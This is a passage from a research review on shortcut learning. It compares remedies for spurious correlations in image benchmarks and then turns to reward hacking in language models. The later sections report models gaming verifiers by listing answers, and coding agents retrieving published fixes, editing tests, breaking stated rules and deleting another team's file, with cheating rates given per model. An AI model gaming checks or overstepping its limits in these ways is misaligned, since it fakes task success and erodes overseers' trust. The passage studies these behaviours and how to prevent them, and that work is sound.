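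Averaging can also hide harm. Suppose 90% of the test photographs show cows on grass and 10% show cows on a beach. One model recognises 90% of the cows on grass and 60% of those on the beach, which averages 87%. Another relies more on grass and recognises 95% and 30% respectively. Its average is higher, at 88.5%, although it misses far more cows on the beach. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such cases and found coherent subsets of the test data in which accuracy on the line does not hold.

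*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a compatible explanation for why results differ between benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, the spurious signal has few dimensions and shifts strongly, which favours methods that use group labels or match the statistics of features. The shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtler and involve many dimensions, so the conditions under which these methods provably work may not hold.

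### Four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separated shortcuts from other problems that lower accuracy on rare groups. They split a classifier's probability for a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] · [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] · P(y)

Here "core" stands for the core features of the input x, and a for its other attributes, such as the background. They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and testing, so any trouble comes from the attributes or from the class frequencies. This gives four basic kinds of shift:

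- Spurious correlation: cows mostly appear on grass, and other animals don't.
- Attribute imbalance: few photographs of any animal show snow.
- Class imbalance: few photographs show cows.
- Attribute generalisation: the test photographs include snow, but no training photograph does.

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with 16 random combinations of settings per method, and trained over 10,000 models. Their main comparison used no group labels for training or for choosing models, so the methods that need groups treated each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets. They list spurious correlation as a problem in Waterbirds and CelebA, class and attribute imbalance in CheXpert (chest X-rays), attribute imbalance in MultiNLI, and attribute generalisation in ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds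 of photographs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | ImageNetBG | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 77.0% | 60.1% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 66.8% | 77.7% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 76.4% | 64.5% |
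| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 78.2% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 74.4% | 66.2% |

CRT, like DFR, retrains only the last layer on balanced data. The two have the best averages, but their results vary a lot across datasets. DFR did worse than standard training on six of the 12 datasets. Its whole advantage comes from large gains on four: Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and a set of chest X-rays from several hospitals. Its lead on Waterbirds probably comes partly from the held-out images it retrains on, because the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds within each type of bird. That balance would supply some of the information in group labels without anyone providing the labels.

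A further experiment compared balancing the data for the last layer with balancing it for the rest of the network. Balancing for the last layer raised accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance, but made no difference under attribute imbalance. Balancing for the earlier layers raised accuracy by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it everywhere else. Under attribute generalisation, both lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. These results fit the earlier finding that networks often learn the core features despite a shortcut and then give them too little weight. Reweighting existing features can't be expected to help when an attribute, such as snow, is missing from the training data.

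### Two broad comparisons from 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison like DomainBed for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, on 95 pairings of training and test domains from six datasets. They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on standard training and that none is consistently best. For example, MBCD had the highest accuracy at recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound (64.9%, against 59.8% for standard training), but the lowest at diagnosing faults in motors (69.1%, against 69.9% for standard training).

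Some of their results are more encouraging. When models trained on several domains, MOOSA, which trains the network on extra tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, had higher average accuracy than standard training in all ten combinations of dataset and input type, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also beat standard training in all ten. A large gap remains on the motors, where MOOSA reached 78.2% and a model trained on the target domain reached 99.9%. The domains are different kitchens, operating conditions and collections of film clips, so the results measure general robustness more than reliance on any particular shortcut.

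Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested known shortcuts under much harsher conditions. They used five image datasets. Four of these had two versions, symmetric and asymmetric, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric versions, it was informative about only one group of images. In both, a rare group had eight training and two validation images.

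They applied five methods to the same biased networks: DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC removes the direction in the internal features that encodes the shortcut, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the image is added to the training set with its old label. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups. The squares are artificial images with background brightness as the shortcut, the tissue slides come from two hospitals and their colour cast differs by hospital, and the follicle images show real ovarian follicles whose size is a misleading clue to their maturity.

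| Method | Squares, symmetric | Tissue slides, asymmetric | Follicles | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 81.5% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets, but on the asymmetric tissue slides it did not improve average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. It also received generous supervision, because Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a network trained on balanced data, which evaluated four generated images for every original, or about 4,000 in all.

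### One shortcut in three kinds of medical and test images

The medical-imaging benchmark by Müller and Berens holds the amount of confounding fixed and varies the remedy. It has three tasks, each with one shortcut:

- Telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, where the thickness of the strokes is the shortcut.
- Detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the patient's sex is the shortcut.
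- Detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, where an artificial filter that imitates image noise is the shortcut.

Müller and Berens selected the training images so that both classes were equally common and the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. They tested every model on three sets of images. The first was the dataset's original test set, which for the eye scans contained no filtered images. The second was a balanced set, in which the shortcut carried no information about the label, and the third was an inverted set, in which the shortcut matched the wrong label 95% of the time.

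The scores are AUROCs, the chance that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Each cell gives the original, balanced and inverted results:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96 / 95 / 88 | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| Adversarial training | 98 / 97 / 96 | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
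| Adversarial training, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 96 | 85 / 85 / 72 | 99 / 97 / 92 |
| Distance correlation | 97 / 96 / 92 | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 99 / 98 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
| Mutual information | 97 / 96 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 97 / 96 / 97 | 86 / 86 / 84 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 97 / 96 / 91 | 74 / 74 / 49 | 99 / 94 / 82 |
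| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 97 | 82 / 82 / 77 | 99 / 97 / 93 |

Maximum mean discrepancy is another penalty on dependence between the features for the label and those for the shortcut. It compares the distributions of the two sets of features.

Distance correlation with rebalancing scored highest on all three inverted tests, though mutual information without rebalancing tied with it on the digits and the X-rays. Training on the digits took 501 minutes with mutual information and three minutes with distance correlation and rebalancing.

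The original and balanced tests would have revealed much less than the reversed one. On the X-rays, standard training scored 79% on both, but only 46%, slightly worse than guessing, when the correlation was reversed. How much the remedies helped also depended on the strength of the correlation in training. On the digits, none helped much until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of the training images, whereas on the X-rays several already helped at 70–85%.

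Müller and Berens also measured how accurately another classifier could identify the shortcut from the features meant for the label, where chance is 50%. After standard training, its accuracy was 80% on the digits, 85% on the X-rays and 84% on the eye scans. After rebalancing alone it was 84%, 67% and 80%, and adding distance correlation lowered it to 52%, 54% and 55%. Rebalancing therefore left most of the information about stroke thickness in place, yet it raised the inverted score on the digits from 88% to 97%, which shows that a network can carry information about a shortcut without relying on it much.

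### Does it pay to combine remedies?

These results support one particular combination of remedies more than combining remedies in general. Distance correlation alone barely helped on the X-rays, with an inverted score of 49%. Adding rebalancing raised the score to 85%, but rebalancing alone reached 84%. On the digits, the combination was also only one point better than rebalancing alone.

On the eye scans, the combination did help, scoring 98% against 90%, and all four penalties did better than rebalancing. On the X-rays, three of the four did not, and adversarial training lowered the score from 84% to 72%. Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because, as described earlier, predicting the label conflicts with being independent of a shortcut that is correlated with the label. This doesn't explain why mutual information did well without rebalancing.

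### How the comparison shapes the verdict

The baseline alone can change a verdict. The worst-group accuracy of standard training on CelebA was 41.1% for Sagawa and colleagues and 79.7% for Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned it more. Yang and colleagues got 57.6%. A new method that scores 70% would look 29 points better than standard training in one of these papers, 12 points better in another and 10 points worse in the third. (The setups differ in other ways too, so tuning needn't explain the whole range.)

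The rule for choosing a model matters as much as the number of models tried. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules that need no group labels. When they chose when to stop training by overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 15.0 points lower than with the best possible choice, and 30.9 points lower on CheXpert. When they chose by the accuracy of the worst *class*, the gap was only 1.8 points on average.

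That rule probably works because the worst group often belongs to the rarer or harder class. It would fail on Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets. A model that used only the shortcut would score 98% on both classes of the validation set, so the rule would select it over a model that used the core feature and scored 95%. Group labels don't fully solve the problem there either, because with two validation images in a rare group, changing one answer moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5.

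A larger training set can shrink the differences between methods. On a version of Colored MNIST with a shortcut that appears fairly mild, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports out-of-distribution accuracy of 69.0% for standard training on 500 images and 82.0% for a model given only grey digits. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%.

Pretraining can make several remedies look better at once. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when the network had first trained on larger and more varied collections of images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization doesn't address pretrained weights, although they may leak information about the supposedly unseen domain. The risk has grown with datasets collected from across the web. Mayilvahanan,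 Zimmermann and colleagues note in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) that these datasets cover so many domains that they may include the test domain. Müller and Berens, like Delzer and Bender, avoided this problem by training their networks from scratch.

Nearly all the tests with large gains also involve a shortcut that the researchers chose in advance. Hong and colleagues similarly note that many of the remedies assume designers know the spurious feature. Other shortcuts in the same data can go unmeasured. For example, Delzer and Bender noticed that a black bar across some of their tissue slides appeared only on healthy tissue, but none of their group scores would show whether a network used it.

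Judging remedies by worst-group accuracy can favor models with lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model that detects 60 of them and raises 45 false alarms has a precision of 57%. A corrected model might detect 85 and raise 135 false alarms. This would raise the worst accuracy on either group from 60% to 85% but lower precision to 39%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision in real datasets.

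### Is simple balancing good enough?

The ranking of methods changes from dataset to dataset, and gains on most unfamiliar domains are small. But concluding that nothing works against shortcuts would rely too heavily on benchmarks where few shortcuts do harm. When Müller and Berens reversed a known shortcut in the X-rays, plain rebalancing was 38 points better than standard training.

A more practical reading is that balancing the data or retraining the last layer is enough for anyone with group labels. Yang and colleagues' averages support this, as do two of Müller and Berens's three tasks. Delzer and Bender's results seem to count against it, since DFR gained only four points on average. They suspect that changing only the last layer may not be enough when the features are simple, as in the squares.

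However, their version of CFKD also changed only the last layer, and it reached 94.5% on the symmetric squares. The difference came from the data. CFKD used newly generated images, while DFR used 32 images, eight from each group, which the network had usually memorised already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, DFR gained 10.2 points, compared with an average of 3.4 on the other eight datasets. Last-layer retraining therefore looks good enough when there are group labels and a fair number of rare examples that the network hasn't memorised.

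The eye scans provide the clearest evidence for doing more than rebalancing. Rebalancing alone scored 90% on the inverted test, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. Adding a distance correlation penalty raised the score to 98%, with almost no variation between runs. The penalty uses the same shortcut labels as rebalancing, and it lengthened training from six minutes to ten.

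## Do large pretrained models still learn shortcuts, and do the same remedies work?

Most networks in the comparisons so far were small by current standards, and the researchers usually chose the shortcut in advance. *Foundation models* are much larger networks trained on broad collections of images or text and then reused for many tasks. A broad collection contains more exceptions to any one shortcut, such as cows away from grass, which may be why wider pretraining raised worst-group accuracy in the 2023 comparison of 20 methods. But breadth doesn't help against a pattern that runs through the whole collection. Many developers also now add a training stage that rewards correct final answers, which allows shortcuts that no image classifier could take, such as copying the answer from a file.

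### The camera as a shortcut

A *vision encoder* turns an image into a list of numbers that other systems can use. Stojnić and colleagues also argue that encoders pick up camera and processing traces because these traces help predict the subject. For example, photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, so a trace of the lens is a clue to what the picture shows.

They measured such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. V between an image's JPEG settings and its class was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both links are weak, but networks pretrained on the larger version encoded more of the traces, and the traces interfered more with their classifications. More data made this shortcut slightly worse, although small differences in the training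 recipes may also have contributed.

To measure interference, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by its most similar reference images. They first gave reference images of the correct class the same JPEG settings as the test image and gave all the others different settings, then did the reverse. An encoder that ignores compression would score the same both times.

They also created the correlation themselves by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, saving a chosen share of its images with that setting and giving the rest random settings. As the share rose, the trained networks became more sensitive to JPEG settings and to traces of other processing, such as resizing. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same link between class and compression. With no correlation, a network's features barely revealed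 the JPEG setting.

The same thing happened when captions replaced class labels. The researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each from 40 million web photographs with camera data. The sets had V values of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and encoders trained on the most correlated set showed the most interference.

The augmentation that made networks less sensitive to these traces also raised a ResNet50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on artistic renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. To correct encoders that are already trained, the researchers added a single linear layer and trained it adversarially to hide the JPEG settings. Its loss keeps the new features close to the old ones, pushes apart the features of images that share a setting, and makes a classifier's guesses about the setting as uncertain as possible. The images need no manual labeling because the researchers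 compress them themselves.

The extra layer reduced interference in CLIP, SigLIP and several other encoders without lowering their accuracy on ImageNet. It often helped on out-of-distribution images too, but sometimes did harm to DINOv2, which was less sensitive to begin with. (DINOv2 trains without class labels or captions, so it has less use for clues to the subject.)

Networks trained on Stable Diffusion images relied on traces about as much as networks trained on ImageNet, even though the generated images were all saved with the same high-quality settings. The generator seems to imitate the traces in its training photographs, which is a concern for remedies that fill gaps in a dataset with generated images.

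### Why rewarding answers resembles training on labels alone

A language model first learns to predict text. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes out some reasoning and an answer, a program called a verifier or checker tests the answer, and training makes outputs that pass more likely. For a question x, training maximises

expected reward = Σ_o r(o) · P(o | x)

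Here o is a complete output, including the reasoning, and r(o) is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. DeepProbLog's formula has the same form, with concept vectors in place of outputs and the rules in place of the checker. Both formulas give the same credit to every way of reaching an accepted result. Marconato and colleagues argue that reasoning shortcuts arise however a neural-symbolic model implements its reasoning step, and because the formulas are so similar, their argument seems to extend to language models.

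The resemblance is only partial. A pretrained language model already connects the word "pedestrian" with people on foot, so it is unlikely to consistently swap pedestrians and red lights. Many faulty lines of reasoning also produce wrong answers on some questions. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes a model that must pick certain bits from a random string and say whether the number of 1s among them is odd. If it picks one wrong bit, its final answer is still right half the time, and training reinforces the faulty reasoning whenever that happens.

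Over many strings, the correct choice of bits earns an average reward of 1 and the faulty one 0.5, so the reward favours the intended rule, whereas the swapped driving concepts earn the full reward on every image. But any wrong choice of bits earns 0.5, whether it contains one mistake or five, so correcting only some of the mistakes brings no extra reward. This is a reason to start with short problems, where there is less to get right at once, and the paper proves that a curriculum of this general kind can help.

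The effect of RLVR on reasoning depends on the task. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) applied RLVR to models that had not previously undergone it, using puzzles from ReasoningGym. It measured whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning and whether GPT-4o mini could check the answer from that reasoning. Both measures tended to rise on geometry problems, but on matrix manipulation, accuracy could improve while both measures fell and the reasoning shrank to vague or incomplete plans.

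### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that reason well still take shortcuts when a checker allows it. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that predicts a train's direction from its cars, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. A simple checker accepts the rule if it gives the right direction for every listed train.

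A list of each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on) can also pass this check, but it gives no direction for any new train. To catch such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same output again. A rule like "has a red car" still works after the renaming, but "train 0" no longer refers to anything. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

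The table covers the 250 hardest of the 1,000 puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two columns, because the simple checker accepts both correct rules and shortcuts.

| Model | Correct rule | Shortcut | Accepted by the simple checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
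| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano found the rule in only 3% of these puzzles, but the simple checker makes it look much better at them than GPT-5.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR. None of the models trained without it, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, produced any, though the researchers had to presume which OpenAI models had been trained with it. RLVR doesn't always have this effect, since two OLMo-3 models trained with it produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13 in 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 Nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so totals across models mostly reflect its results.

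With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini produced more shortcuts but also far more correct rules. A plausible explanation is that models produce a list after trying and failing to find a rule, and a model that stops early does not get as far as producing the list.

The training experiment is better evidence about the cause because its two runs differed only in the checker. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and the other with the renaming checker. In the first copy, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the simple checker's score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of puzzle.

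Like targeted augmentation, renaming requires somebody to know what to vary. A rule that lists every eastbound train by its full description instead of its name would still classify the renamed trains correctly, as long as no westbound train matched one of the descriptions. Testing on new trains would catch this rule as well as one that lists names.

### Cheating on agent tasks

*Agents* are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, and they have many more ways to reach an accepted result. In the training runs and tests that *Maco-RL* (2026) describes, coding agents looked for existing solutions in their environment. One that was supposed to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, retrieved the published fix from the project's version history. Another copied the finished code from a leftover build folder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the same behaviour in another model. This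 is usually called *reward hacking*, a term that covers any way of earning the reward without doing the intended task.

The most recent public figures on how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

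| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The uncertainty is considerable, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order among the best models could easily change. The gap between the best models and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

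A low rate on these scenarios may not carry over to others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. It counted any action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules as cheating. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These are lower bounds, because AISI used an automatic monitor that can miss cases. They also concern older models and a kind of task that encourages rule-breaking, so the difference from Gray Swan's figures isn't evidence of progress.

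### Is cheating the same thing as a learned shortcut?

A cow classifier that relies on grass and an agent that copies a published fix do so for the same reason. Training rewarded that behaviour without distinguishing it from the intended behaviour. Both models score high but may lack the ability that the score should measure.

They differ in whether the intended rule is available to the model. The photographs contain no indication that grass is the wrong clue, whereas the train puzzles include a written request for the pattern in the trains' attributes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI examples in which GPT-5.6 Sol objected to a prohibited action in its own reasoning and then took it, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but treated its case as an exception. "Deliberate" is a fair word for this behaviour,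 at least in the limited sense that the model had represented the rule and acted against it. AISI cautions that cheating does not imply human-like deceptive intent, and it thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

Many cases lie in between. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of cars in the form of a rule, and Helff and colleagues suspect that pressure to conceal the shortcut was the cause. But the task requires a rule, so the model may simply have put the list into the required format. Gray Swan's definition also includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that has to free up space in a shared store deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is using, possibly out of carelessness.

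The remedy depends on this distinction, because a classifier that has never seen a cow on a beach needs different examples, while an agent that already knows a rule and breaks it needs an incentive to follow it, and more information about the rule may do little. Cheating can also spread to other tasks. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere.

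### What reduces reward hacking

The best-supported remedy is a better checker, because Helff and colleagues' two training runs isolate its effect. For agents, the counterpart is to remove shortcuts from the environment. *Maco-RL* removed the version history that exposed fixes, along with build files, installed copies of the project and parallel source folders. It also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that an agent could not pass by editing the tests. Like varying the background in photographs of cows, these changes block only the shortcuts that someone has already found.

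Changing the training data can target a model's tendency to take shortcuts. For *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers collected cases in which the model had used a leaked solution. The model reviewed its faulty reasoning in each case, rewrote that step and continued from the task description. The developers then added the corrected versions to an earlier stage of training, and they report that this improved the model's alignment. Because they also prepared the environments to prevent leaks, the final model's behaviour doesn't show how much the corrected examples contributed.

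*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) takes an approach closer to reweighting. It uses the gradient of each training example, which is the change the example would make to the model's weights. The method flags an example as a likely shortcut when its gradient has little in common with the gradient on a validation set, and when it acts mostly on the words of the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. Training then suppresses the harmful directions in the gradient and keeps the rest. The method depends on its validation set, much as Just Train Twice depends on validation images with group labels. If the same keyword also gives away the answers in the validation set, the gradients will agree and the method will miss the shortcut.

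Training a model to behave well before rewarding it on tasks has so far been weak protection against cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, *character training*, which aims to instil a set of rules or values. It then rewarded the model in coding environments where cheating was easy. The model still cheated on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a solution can pass only by cheating or special-casing the tests.

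Preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, did no better in the train puzzles. The OLMo model that learned to write lists had already gone through this training. It might help more if the comparisons covered this kind of cheating, but a judge who sees only that the tests pass has no reason to prefer the honest answer.

Prompts are the easiest remedy to apply and the easiest to overestimate. An agent told not to read the version history may obey but still look for answers in the build folder. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests for this gap. It plants exploits in command-line tasks so that a program can reliably detect their use, and it varies how much the prompt reveals about them, which separates obedience to a specific ban from general restraint. The train puzzles and AISI's tests are discouraging, since models ignored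 explicit instructions in both.

Rewarding intermediate steps is the nearest equivalent of concept supervision. In the example with bits, a checker that tests each choice would reject a wrong bit every time, while a check of the final answer catches it only half the time. Correcting one mistake out of five would also earn partial reward. The drawback is similar too, since somebody has to know the correct steps. If another model grades them, the model being trained can exploit that grader as well. Step rewards suit tasks with a known procedure much better than open-ended ones, where a good solution may use steps that no one wrote down.

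### Foundation models as a source of concept labels

Foundation models could also help neural-symbolic models avoid shortcuts. Concept labels are effective but expensive, whereas it costs almost nothing to ask a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together, whether a photograph shows a pedestrian.

Such labels can rule out a swap even when some of them are wrong. Suppose a vision-language model confuses pedestrians and red lights in one picture out of ten. The rules alone can't distinguish an extractor with the correct concepts from one with the two swapped, but the first matches 90% of the model's labels and the second matches 10%, so training favours the correct one.

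Systematic errors are harder to deal with. If the vision-language model misses most pedestrians at night, the extractor will tend to learn to miss them too. The rules expose the error when the pedestrian was the only reason to stop, because an empty road doesn't fit the label "stop". If the light was also red, the error goes unnoticed because the red light is enough to explain the label. Many vision-language models also use encoders such as CLIP, so their labels may depend on camera traces.

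*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from vision-language models with expert annotations and concluded that they are not yet an accurate substitute. Concept-bottleneck models trained on the vision-language models' labels had less accurate concepts. Depending on the dataset, the concepts were also more entangled with one another and had more *leakage*, meaning that a concept's output carries information about the final label beyond what its name implies. The paper suggests using the labels more cautiously, for example by considering the vision-language model's confidence and asking people to annotate the concepts it handles badly. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) pursues the second idea, using as few human annotations as possible to refine concept-bottleneck models trained on such labels.

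The vision-language model can also read the concepts itself whenever the system runs, without a separate extractor. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) describes such a system, in which a logical circuit applies the rules exactly. To see where errors come from, the researchers flipped each true concept with a fixed probability and passed the result to the circuit. Every answer was right when no concepts were flipped, so all the errors in this test came from the flipped concepts.

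Small error rates on individual concepts compound. With 21 concepts, as in BDD-OIA, and an independent 5% chance of error on each, all 21 are right in only 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% of images. The label is right more often than that, because some wrong concepts still lead to the right label.

A vision-language model can also be paired with a symbolic search for the rule. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), the model names objects and actions in example images, and the search combines these into a program that separates one class from the other. Averaged over several vision-language models, this did better than asking the same models for the rule directly, including on CLEVR-Hans, where a cube's grey colour was a shortcut. Exact rules are a drawback when some labels are wrong, because the search treats every wrong label as evidence. On one dataset with many annotation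 errors, direct prompting tended to produce loose rules that could accommodate the errors.

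## How can a shortcut be detected, and what helps if it cannot be removed?

Most of the remedies so far depend on someone suspecting a particular shortcut. For neural-symbolic models, part of the search for shortcuts can happen before training, because the rules and the concept combinations in the data determine which wrong concepts would fit the labels.

### Counting shortcuts before training

The counting theorem of Marconato and colleagues gives the number of maps that fit the labels, but checking the candidates one at a time soon becomes impossible. Four yes-or-no concepts already allow 16¹⁶ maps (about 2 × 10¹⁹). The program countrss, which comes with *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, instead writes the conditions as one logical formula, where each solution is a map that fits. It then passes the formula to a model counter, a program that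 counts the solutions without listing them all.

The variables in the formula are the entries of a table of 0s and 1s that records which value the extractor predicts for each true value. The formula requires one predicted value for each true value and the correct label for every training example. Designers can add conditions that describe the extractor's architecture or any concept labels they have. Exact counting works for small tasks, and approximate counters handle larger ones.

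For rules on three bits, a short calculation reproduces the published counts. Pair each predicted bit with a different true bit, which it can copy, flip or ignore (by always being 0 or always being 1). There are six pairings and four treatments for each bit, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. The training data then cut this number down:

| Training data | Maps that fit AND | Maps that fit XOR |
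|---|---|---|
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |

An AND example labeled 1 is much more informative than one labeled 0, because a label of 1 requires all three predicted bits to be 1. The six maps consistent with all eight combinations only reorder the bits, which an extractor that reads each bit in its own place can't do. Designers can make such comparisons before they collect any data or train a model.

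### Searching for one counterexample

Takemura and colleagues check whether a task has any shortcuts by searching for one with answer-set programming, in which a person states logical conditions and a solver finds everything that meets them. For digit addition, the program gives each digit one reading, forbids readings that make a training sum wrong, and excludes the intended set of readings. Any solution is a shortcut, so if the solver finds no solution, the task has no shortcuts.

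In the worst case this search is slow. A shortcut is easy to verify once the solver has found it, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every task.

When the solver finds a shortcut, the repair procedure described earlier requires the model to read one of the misread digits correctly, and the solver searches again. For example, eight one-to-one maps fit the training sums 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Requiring the model to read 1 correctly means it must also read 2 correctly, which leaves two maps. Also requiring it to read 0 correctly leaves only the intended map.

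This was tested on eight tasks from the benchmark suite. Counting was stopped at 10,000 shortcuts, and each search took about half a second or less. The last two columns give the number of constraints that repair added, first when it targeted the shortcuts it had found and then when it chose constraints at random.

| Task | Concepts to map | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Targeted repair | Random repair |
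|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
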